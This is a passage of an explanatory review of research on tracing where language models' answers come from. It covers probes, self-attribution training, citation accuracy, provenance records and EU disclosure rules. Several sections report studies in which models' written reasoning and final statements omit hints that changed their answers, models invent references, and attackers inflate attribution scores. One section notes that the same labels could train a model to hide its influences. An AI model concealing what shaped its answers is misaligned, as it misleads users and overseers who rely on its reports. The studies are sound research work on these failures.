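Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided contradictions by giving the model only one usable source at a time. They built their training data from Wikipedia passages:

1. Choose up to three names from a passage, and test in three ways whether the model can supply each one without the passage.
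2. If it succeeds in any test, remove every mention of the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If it fails all three, leave the name in the passage, so that the model has to read it.
4. Have the model complete a sentence that calls for the name, and record its activations.

The probe takes a weighted average h of the activations from all the network's layers and calculates the probability that the answer came from memory:

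σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the list of weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best probes had F1 scores of up to 0.96, averaged over the two classes. Without further training, the linear probe was right 92–99% of the time on two other sets of questions.

These figures are much higher than those in Abbas and colleagues' study, but the task was easier. In the training data, "memory" always meant that the model knew the name and the passage lacked it, while "context" meant that the passage contained the name and the model didn't know it. A probe could score well by detecting either difference rather than which source the model used. The other two question sets have the same pattern, since one supplied no passages and the other kept only questions that the model couldn't answer alone.

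| Case | Model knows the answer | Prompt contains the answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, memory | Yes | No | Memory |
| Training, context | No | Yes | Context |
| Ordinary retrieval of a known fact | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Brink and colleagues tested several of these shortcuts. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65–0.67, so wording explains part of the probe's success but not most of it. When the model knew a fact and received an irrelevant passage, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't just detect that a passage is present. With unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer's words, accuracy fell to 72% for the linear probe, which kept some useful signal, and to 54% for a more complex probe.

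In the most relevant test, the model received a passage stating a fact it already knew. The linear probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. This rules out the possibility that the probe only detects whether the model knows the fact, which is the weakness of the entropy signal. But a probe that detects whether the passage states the answer would give the same result. Nobody knows the correct labels for these answers, so the 87.1% figure doesn't measure the probe's accuracy or estimate how often models use the passage.

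On contradictory prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, the new probe scored 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for the older one. The model usually has both sources available on these prompts, so this is better evidence that the probe detects something about which source the model uses. But an answer labelled "context" always appears in the prompt and one labelled "memory" normally doesn't, so the probe may partly be detecting whether the prompt contains the answer.

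Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty when they compared models' internal states in *Context or Knowledge*. When asked for the capital of France, their models answered "Paris" whether the document they were given said so or was irrelevant, but the activations differed. The researchers note that this difference could arise because the evidence was available or because the models used it. They also kept the document fixed and varied the instruction about which source to rely on, but did not regard the resulting difference as a pure signal of use either.

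## Can models report which sources they relied on?

Users can also ask a model which of the supplied information its answer depended on. Researchers call the model's reply self-attribution. Leading models are poor at it, although training has made some small open models much better. Models are even less reliable when they name documents from their training data.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

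Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for this by planting biases in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

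Young repeated the test on 12 open models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and it counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged a hint least often when it said they had given the same answer before (35.5%) and most often when it was a stolen answer key (79.4%). DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, compared with 39% in the earlier test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Across all 10,276 influenced answers, the acknowledgment rate was 69.7% under one scoring method and 82.6% under another.

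A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt only told them to select one answer, so there was little reason for the final answer to discuss the hint. The search would also count reasoning that mentioned a hint only to dismiss it.

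*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time.

The hint tests count only omissions, so a model that mentioned every hint would score 100% even if most of the hints had not affected its answers.

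### Scoring both kinds of error

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also count false credit. They give a model a question along with information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that the Suez Canal probably opened in 1867. The model must end its response with a line naming any supplied information that its answer depends on, or "none". They then withhold the information and sample four more answers:

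- The information is influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, and at most once in the four answers without it.
- It is non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer at least three times without it, or did not give that answer in the first place.
- If the model gave the suggested answer twice without it, they leave the case out.

If a model says 1867 after the remark but 1869, 1869, 1867 and 1869 without it, the remark was influential.

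The score is balanced accuracy:

½ · (share of influential cases in which the model names the information + share of non-influential cases in which it does not)

Suppose a suggestion was influential in 10 cases and non-influential in 90. A model that names it in 3 of the 10 and 9 of the 90 is right in 30% of the first group and 90% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is ½ · (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6. A model that always writes "none" is right in 90 of the 100 cases, but its balanced accuracy is ½ · (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing.

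Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each asked once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine models named the suggestion in 1–31% of the cases where it influenced their answer. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, named it more often but also named many suggestions that had made no difference. The table shows six of the eleven models.

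| Model | Named when influential | Named when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Suggestions rarely influenced these models, so the first column is based on only 126 to 396 cases per model. How often a model disclosed an influence also depended on where the information appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 8% of influential user suggestions but 92% of influential answer keys in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

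The wording of the request may explain part of the failure, because "depends on" can mean several things. The researchers gave three open models a stricter instruction, to name only information that had changed their answer. This changed how often the models named the suggestion but hardly improved their accuracy. The researchers did not test the stricter instruction on the frontier models.

The frontier tests took place in early October 2026, a month before the release of Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Fable 5.2 as a model for the hardest technical problems. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but that opinion is about general usefulness. GPT-5 and the much newer GPT-6.1-sol both scored 0.56 in the October tests, which gives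 little reason to expect self-attribution to improve by itself.

### Training the final statement

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, needs no human labels:

1. The model answers a question with a piece of information and writes its attribution line.
2. Four answers without the information show whether it was influential.
3. A program replaces only the attribution line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise the line says "none".
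4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from tools such as web search, and answers from another AI. The table shows balanced accuracy on user suggestions for the four open models. The last column covers only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | Before, 105 questions | After, 105 questions | After, 1,708 questions | After, 1,708 questions, agreeing answers |
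|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The last column is the most informative because it leaves out what users can already see, which is whether an answer matches their suggestion. It covers only matching answers, and on these the trained models still score about 0.7, while a program that credited the user for every match would do no better than guessing. Over all answers, that program would score 0.76–0.89 for the first three models, close to the trained models, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them.

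Training a model to disclose influence in its reasoning did not carry over to its final statement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples but put the acknowledgment in the reasoning. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 for the reasoning and 0.50 for the final statement. Many of the original attribution lines wrongly read "none", but excluding all the original lines from training left the final statement's accuracy at 0.50.

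Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap between predicting an influence and mentioning it. They inserted words into questions, such as "secretly" into a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, and checked whether the model's decision changed. After training on the results, two models could predict which insertions would change their decisions, with a correlation of over 0.66 between predicted and actual changes. Their explanations still didn't mention those insertions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for mentioning an insertion only if it affected the decision raised the correlation between mention and influence from near zero to as much as 0.664. Learning to disclose random inserted words made one of the two models only slightly better at disclosing the influence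 of a user's opinion, and didn't help the other.

CREDIT's gains also carried over only partly. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts, although neither was in its training. Rewording these prompts reduced the gains to 0.04 and 0.08. Balanced accuracy barely rose for notes in the system prompt.

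Longer passages arguing for a wrong answer are closer to ordinary retrieval. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited such a passage in 98% of cases where it influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it did not. After training, it did so in 86–92% and 21–38% of those cases, respectively. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75 after training. But when another AI's answer was the influential piece, the two trained Qwen models named it less than a tenth of the time. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at crediting other sources, because it learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none".

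After training, Qwen3-8B still made errors in 339 of 2,121 responses, about one in six. Annotators examined 50 omissions, where the model failed to credit information it had used, and 50 false credits, where it wrongly credited information. In 48 of the false credits, the model would have given the same answer without the information. For example, it answered that a Monopoly set contains 32 houses and reported that it would not have given that answer without the user's suggestion, but it also answered 32 all four times it was asked without the suggestion. In 32 of the omissions, the model presented an answer taken from the information as its own knowledge. Both errors were more common when the model's answers without the information varied.

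### Prediction or observation?

Training teaches the model to predict what it would have answered without the information. It could learn to do this without observing how it produced the answer. On answers that adopted the user's suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggestion had an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting whether the suggestion had influenced the answer. Adding the model's attribution statement raised this to 0.87, so the statement contains extra information, though the model may only have learned to estimate which facts it can recall. Zhou and colleagues claim that the model's self-attributions are accurate, but they don't claim that it introspects.

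Even so, a model's report can depend on what happened while it was answering. Afendulev and colleagues gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. A model stores each token's keys and values and reuses them for later tokens. The researchers edited the stored keys and values after the model answered but before asking about the source.

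Replacing the document at this stage never changed the report, even though the models could quote the new document. Another test paired two runs in which a model answered "Paris". In the first run, the document stated that Paris is the capital of France. In the second, it was about snow melting on hills. The researchers copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The model then reported that its answer had come from the document, even though that document was about snow. The report matched the run that supplied the numbers in every pair tested, on all four models.

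The models therefore did not produce their reports by comparing the answer with the document afterwards. But the stored numbers may reflect only the document's availability. The models reported "document" even for facts they already knew, and the researchers kept only the runs that began with the expected report, so the experiment doesn't measure the reports' accuracy. However, shifting the numbers in a fixed direction while the model was answering made it switch between the document and its memory in 51–85% of cases, despite instructions to do the opposite, which links the numbers to actual use.

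For many purposes, it is enough for a model to predict accurately what it would have answered without a particular source. If a user suggests 1869 and the model answers 1869, the user wants to know whether it would have given that answer anyway. An accurate prediction is enough for this, however the model makes it. It is not enough for an investigator who needs to know which of two sources the model used when either alone would have led to the same answer.

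Asking the model again without the information is a better check. In CREDIT's tests, one extra answer matched the four-sample labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly inflated because that answer was one of the four. But the check requires extra runs for every piece of information, and a user often can't remove a system prompt or a tool's result. Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks where the stakes are high, partly because readers may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. They also warn that someone could use the same labels to train a model to hide what influenced it.

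### References recalled from memory

When no documents are supplied, users may ask a model to name a published source for its answer. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (Zuccon, 2023), ChatGPT's answers were at least partly correct about half the time, but only 14% of the references it gave existed.

Newer models give more accurate references but remain unreliable. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply the reference removed from each of 69 biomedical passages without a web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and 14.9% were correct in every detail. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that could not be found and 31.8% were fully correct. The task may have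 been unusually hard, because 50 of the removed references were themselves made-up references that had appeared in published papers, and some of those passages may have had no suitable source.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Models that named a real paper often gave the right first author and made up the other authors. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid references from 13 models ranged from 14% to 95%, and letting models search online did not consistently help.

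Even a correct reference doesn't show where the model learned the fact. These prompts asked only for a suitable paper. A model could also know a paper's title from other papers' reference lists without having trained on the paper itself.

### Teaching models to name their training documents

Ordinary training does not teach a model to connect a fact with the document that stated it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to add this connection in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a small model, TinyLlama, on the documents and their identifiers, then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the matching identifiers. They tested it on the other half.

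When the document's identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those answers. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document failed, apparently because the model linked it to the whole text instead of to single facts. This placement worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from shuffled copies of that document, so a correct citation named the text that had taught the fact. This differs from real training data, which repeats most facts many times.

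Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real text from Wikipedia, the web and scientific papers, along with invented documents, and identified each document by its title. Adding the title to each passage gave Qwen2.5-7B a citation precision of 2.4% on questions about scientific papers, and repeating the title after every fact raised this to 2.5%. They then generated questions and answers to train the model to recall a document's facts from its title and the title from a fact. Precision rose to 32.6% for scientific papers and from 2.4% to 24.4% for the invented documents, but the extra training text was about seven times as long as the original.

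The models were much better at recognising a document than at citing it. In a test using only the invented documents, the fully trained model named the title 95% of the time when shown the whole text, but only 54% of the time when given a question and its own answer. A model that had only seen each document and title many times scored 75% and 6% on the same two tasks.

The Wikipedia results show why a correct title is weak evidence that a model relied on that source. Without any training on the documents, Qwen2.5-7B had a precision of 20%, probably because Wikipedia titles are easy to guess. A model that says the Suez Canal opened in 1869 could cite the article "Suez Canal" even if it learned the year elsewhere. GPT-4.1 scored 23% on Wikipedia and 0% on web pages and scientific papers, though the researchers could not restrict it to the list of valid titles as they did with Qwen. For Wikipedia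 and web pages, they counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim. They did not retrain the model without the cited documents, so the scores don't show whether it learned the answers from those documents.

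## What would a trustworthy record of sources require?

A trustworthy record would let an outsider check where an answer came from without relying on the model's or the developer's account. A company that runs a retrieval system could already keep most of this record for the passages it gives the model. For training data, only the developers of fully open models come close to providing such a record, and even they can't test how a single document affected a large model.

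Epistemic lineage is the inspectable record of where a stated belief came from and how it changed. In *The Ancestry of Belief*, a position paper from the company Metavolve Labs, MacPherson argues that people, institutions and AI systems often have to act on beliefs they can't verify, and that a belief's history should guide how far they trust it. People must also be able to follow the record, so storing everything isn't enough. MacPherson concedes that a permanent record "preserves a lie as faithfully as a fact". If a model misreads a page and gives the wrong year for the Suez Canal, a perfect lineage would lead to the misread sentence, but the answer would still be wrong.

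Scholars use citations to check claims, credit authors and trace where information came from. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, observes that research on language models' citations has dealt almost entirely with checking claims. A record that also supports credit and tracing must meet more requirements, each corresponding to a known way attribution can fail.

### Seven requirements

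**A trustworthy record would include a complete, fixed copy of the text the model received.** Web pages change and disappear, so a link may not lead to that text. An operator can save the whole prompt, a copy of each retrieved page and the exact version of the model. Saving five 10-kilobyte pages for each of a million answers takes 50 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. For training data, the developer would need to keep every document from every stage of training and the order in which they were used. Silvello considers citing training data realistic only for open models with documented corpora.

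A trustworthy record of sources needs to state what each number measures. When either of two pages would have been enough to produce an answer, each page can support the answer, score 0 when it alone is deleted, and still receive half the credit. If a record gives only a number, the reader has to guess which of these it means. Any developer could fix this with very little effort by labelling the number.

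A trustworthy record requires testing the attribution method on the system in use, because a method that worked on a small model may fail on a larger one with a different system prompt and search engine. If the system retrieves five pages, an operator can run the model 32 times, once with each subset of the pages. Researchers have run comparable tests for training data only on small models, fine-tuning and short stretches of training.

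**A unit that is stable across training runs.** Rankings of single passages can change almost completely when a developer trains the same model again. Larger groups of documents are easier to test. Suppose that removing a group shifts the average loss by δ, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ. To measure the shift with a standard error half its size, we need n runs with the group and n without it, where

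n = 8(σ/δ)²

If a publisher's whole collection has ten times the effect of a single document, measuring that effect therefore takes only a hundredth as many training runs, for instance 8 with the collection and 8 without it, instead of 800 of each. That is feasible for small models but not for frontier ones.

A trustworthy record must report uncertainty, including when an answer has no identifiable source. A ranking always has a document at the top, even when thousands of documents each had a tiny effect. Likewise, a model that must end every sentence with a citation will cite a source even when none shaped the sentence. Operators can let a system return no source, but they need test cases with known sources to decide when it should. For retrieved pages, the record also needs an entry for "either memory or the pages", because current detectors can't reliably tell which the model used.

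A trustworthy record would have to resist manipulation, because people will try to raise their scores once scores determine payments or visibility. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each organisation sends updates to a server, which scores each update by how much it improves the model. The attacker adds a few artificial examples from categories missing in its own data and adjusts them so that its update has a normal size and points in the direction the model was already moving. The attacker's score rises and most other participants' shares fall, but the model's accuracy stays about the same, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

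Authors whose work ends up in a language model's training data have less control than these participants, who send an update in every round and see the model's response. But an author can still publish duplicates or add phrases that match likely answers. Resisting manipulation also conflicts with the requirement to state the question, because Gao and colleagues' attacker benefits from knowing what kind of score the server uses. Nobody has shown that any attribution method for language models can withstand manipulation by people paid according to its scores.

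A trustworthy record would need to continue past the first source, because the page a model used may have copied its facts from somewhere else. Some curated databases keep such histories, but most web pages don't, so someone usually has to follow the references by hand. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Content Provenance Tracing*, the Forethought Foundation has proposed a tool that would show the citations, original data and assumptions behind any claim. The tool would depend on people and organisations recording this information.

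### What developers disclose

Fully open developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training text, so outsiders can search it and retrain small models on parts of it. Most commercial developers publish only descriptions of their training text. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content.

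Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the template for this summary has three sections. One identifies the provider, the model and the kinds of data. Another lists the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The last covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data.

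The summary can't show whether a model trained on a particular page. It might name an encyclopedia's website without showing whether the provider collected the article on the Suez Canal, or which version. It also doesn't give the exact amount of data. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the template's broad size bands often group very different models together. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", and the Act asks for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed.

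The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Compliance was slow at first. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing brief descriptions that fell far short of the template.

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. Providers can now be fined up to 3% of their turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU had postponed some of the Act's other duties, but the only delayed rules listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) are those for high-risk systems.

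By then, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here!*. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since the lab found those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by accident, on separate pages. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models whose summaries it could not find. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, takes this as a sign that the cooperative period before enforcement has ended.

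### Proving what a model trained on

Cryptography could make a developer's private record harder to falsify. A hash function turns a document into a short fingerprint, and finding a different document with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A developer can hash every training document, then hash the fingerprints in pairs, and continue until one remains. Publishing this last fingerprint commits the developer to the whole list without revealing it.

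To prove later that a document was on the list, the developer shows the document and one fingerprint from each level of the tree. For a corpus of 365 million passages, that takes 29 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte. The developer can prove that a document was not on the list only if the list is sorted, and even then the list could contain a paraphrase or a slightly different copy.

A commitment doesn't prove that the model trained on the list, or on nothing else. To check this, the developer could also commit to copies of the weights saved throughout training. An auditor would pick stretches of training at random, repeat them with the listed data, and check that each saved copy leads to the next. If a fraction f of the stretches used undisclosed data, k checks would find at least one of them with probability

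1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the stretches used hidden data, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one stretch in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. Computers also round numbers differently, so repeating an honestly recorded stretch doesn't give exactly the same result. The auditor therefore has to accept small deviations, which could hide a small amount of extra data.

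The auditor in this scheme has to see the training data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but producing one for a training run takes far more computation than the training itself. These proofs would assure people that an attribution method had searched the right corpus, but they wouldn't identify the documents behind an answer.

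### Where the chain breaks

When a page credits its own sources, we can pass the credit along. Silvello describes this as transitive credit: if one work contributed to another, it also shares in the credit for whatever used the second work. Suppose an answer owes 60% to page 2 and 40% to page 4. Page 2 took half its content from an encyclopedia, and page 4 took all of it. The encyclopedia's share of the answer is then

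0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.7

This calculation needs a reliable percentage at every step. Silvello notes that existing systems do the calculation only in curated databases that record where each entry came from.

AI-written pages break the chain of sources because their authors may not know where the facts came from. If one model wrote all three pages that give 1869, they count as one source, and their agreement is weak evidence for the date. Srivastava's *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* proposes a network that links each text to the people and models that produced it. Such a network could show that the three pages came from the same model, but only if publishers disclosed which model they had used. It still would not show where that model learned the date.

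Summaries passed between AI agents cause a similar problem within a single system. Suppose a search agent reads page 2 and writes a summary, which a second agent uses to answer the question. Deleting the summary may show that the answer depended on it. To test page 2, the operator has to delete the page and run both agents again, because the search agent might find the same year elsewhere. Each handover can also lose the source. If each one keeps the right source 95% of the time, five keep it only 77% of the time. An operator can prevent much of this by giving every passage an identifier and saving each agent's full input, but can't do so for an outside agent that returns only its conclusions.

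Sources are hardest to trace when a developer trains one model on text written by another. This is called distillation when the new model, the student, learns to imitate the older one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher learned the canal's date from an encyclopedia and wrote it into a synthetic quiz, and the student learned it from the quiz. The encyclopedia article isn't in the student's training data, so searching even a complete copy of that data won't find it.

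To test the effect of removing the article, a developer would have to retrain the teacher without it, regenerate the synthetic text, and train the student on the result. A developer who used another company's model as the teacher can't do this. Filtering the synthetic text for mentions of the source would not help either, since a model trained on number lists from a model that favored owls picked up the same preference, though the lists never mentioned owls. The EU template requires providers to describe their synthetic data, so a summary can at least show that there is a gap in the chain from source to student.

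### Prototype language models

Most attribution methods look for sources after a model has been trained. Pang and colleagues contrast this with building traceability into the model beforehand. Several recent models have it built in through changes to how they make predictions.

An ordinary language model ends its calculation with a list of numbers z, the final hidden state, and multiplies it by a table W to get a score for every possible next token. In *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Harvard and the company Guide Labs add a step to this. Their model, PRISM, compares z with thousands of learned lists called prototypes and keeps only the most similar ones, for instance 32 out of 16,384. The scores are then

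Wr + a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + …

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to z, and r is the part of z that the prototypes leave unexplained. Training pulls each prototype towards the hidden states of real passages, so researchers can look up the training passages nearest to it.

One prototype is active just before a year, as after "lasted until America entered World War II in", and makes 1945 and 1941 more likely. If a similar prototype helped produce "1869", its nearest passages might be about wars and treaties instead of canals. The trace would then correctly describe the last step of the calculation without showing where the model learned the date.

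PRISM lowered accuracy slightly on one corpus but not on another. Ley and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion weights on 10 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over seven tests. On one corpus, PRISM scored 48.95% and an ordinary model scored 48.89%. On the other, PRISM scored 47.32% and the ordinary model scored 49.67%. PRISM trained at 97% of the ordinary model's speed.

PRISM's main advantage is speed. Using stored records of which prototypes each training passage activates, it scored passages 470 times faster than EK-FAC, the approximate influence function that Grosse and colleagues used. The test covered only five queries, on a model with 124 million weights trained on children's stories. PRISM's rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but both are estimates, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is correct.

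Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 prototypes that they associated with sexual content. This reduced the average rating for such content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2, and the quality of the text stayed the same. The result shows that the prototypes affect the output, but not that the model learned the behaviour from the passages nearest to them. Ley and colleagues leave retraining tests to future work and point out that retraining would also change the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes are active.

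### Keeping text in a searchable store

Another approach keeps some of the text outside the weights. kNN-LM, a design from 2019, goes through a collection of text and saves the model's hidden state at every position together with the token that came next. When the model writes, it finds the saved states most similar to its current one, and each of them votes for its own next token. The probability of a token w is

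λ · p_store(w) + (1 − λ) · p_weights(w)

where λ sets how much the store counts.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the weights alone give "1869" a probability of 0.4. In the store, an entry from page 2 has 50% of the votes and an entry from page 4 has 30%, both for 1869, while a third entry has 20% for 1867. The probability of "1869" is then 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.5, and page 2's entry supplies 0.125 of it. If we delete that entry and no other takes its place, page 4's share of the votes rises to 60%, and the probability falls to 0.45. So even with an exact trace, the 0.125 that page 2's entry supplies differs from the 0.05 drop caused by deleting it.

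Deleting an entry is a real removal test and takes almost no time, but in kNN-LM it removes only part of the source's effect, because the weights were usually trained on the same text. SILO, a 2023 design, avoids this by training the weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text and keeping riskier text, such as copyrighted books, in the store. Deleting a book then removes its whole contribution without retraining. On kinds of text missing from the weights' training data, the store closed about 90% of the performance gap between SILO and a model trained on a broader corpus. But searching the store for every token slows the model down, and the trace doesn't cover anything the weights learned from their training text.

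### Suppressing memory

If a model can't recall facts, its answers have to come from its context or from guessing. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (*Knowledgeless Language Models*, 2026) tried to create such models by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. They did the same to each question and its passages, then restored the names in the answer. A model asked when the Suez Canal opened would see a placeholder instead of the name, so it would need a passage that gives the date.

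Each model trained on placeholders had an ordinary counterpart of the same size. In a pair with 1.7 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the placeholder model had 3.7% accuracy on factual questions without passages, and the ordinary model had 33.8%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, the placeholder model did better than the ordinary one. In a pair trained on 10 billion tokens, it scored 44.9 on questions from real users, while the ordinary model scored 35.7.

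The placeholder model is nearly useless for factual questions without a search system. It also had a higher loss during training, and all the models were small and needed fine-tuning for each test. The software missed an estimated 10–13% of names and left dates and other numbers in place. When search was optional, 13.2% of the placeholder model's answers still had no support in the retrieved passages, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model.

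Cohen and colleagues' design rules out most answers from memory. That would make it much easier to interpret a test that deletes passages to see which ones the answers depend on, but they did not run one. The design doesn't identify the right page when several give the same year, and it can't show where the model learned to reason or write.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs, which also worked on PRISM, released a model with 8 billion weights. The model passes its predictions through about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, about 100,000 that it discovered during training, and a remainder. Their contributions add up exactly to the score for each token. In a test on new text, over 84% of the total came from the concepts.

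The company's claims about training data have weakened. Its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), promised to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them. In March, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described tracing a harmful output to the documents that "shaped" it. But the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, says "We do not claim training influence". The method compares the model's internal representation of its answer with those of training passages and returns the most similar passages. It could return an article about the canal even if the model had learned the date elsewhere, so its results are closer to evidence that a passage supports the answer than evidence that it contributed to the answer.

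Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Adding the concepts raised the loss slightly, and this increase did not grow with model size.

In a LessWrong post also called *Steerling-8B*, a critic objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. The objection is too strong for the model's last step, where removing a concept changes the score by exactly the amount shown. But a concept may represent more than its label describes. Guide Labs itself gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The exact sum holds only within the model's design, and the company has not tested the training-data trace by retraining the model.

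### Paying authors and auditing a medical answer

Suppose a developer wants to share a year's licensing income among publishers, and a hospital wants to check an answer about the maximum dose of a drug for patients with kidney disease. They need different records:

| | Paying authors | Auditing a medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of the model's value came from each publisher? | Does the guideline support this dose, and did the answer depend on it? |
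| Unit | A publisher's whole collection | A sentence in a particular version of the guideline |
| Model | The average over many training runs | The exact system that gave the answer |
| No identifiable source | A common fund, divided by an agreed rule | A warning to check the dose before using it |
| Main risk of manipulation | Duplicates and text written to raise scores | Planted or altered pages in the search results |
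| Past the first source | To the author whose work others copied | To the trials behind the guideline |

To decide how much to pay each publisher, the developer could train small models with and without that publisher's collection. With 20 publishers, this would take 168 runs if the developer did 8 without each collection and 8 on the full data, which all the comparisons can share. But if two publishers cover the same subjects, removing either one may change little, and both would be underpaid. Dividing the credit fairly would require removing publishers in various combinations, which takes more runs. The developer would also have to assume that the shares measured on small models apply to the large one, which nobody has tested at the scale of a commercial model.

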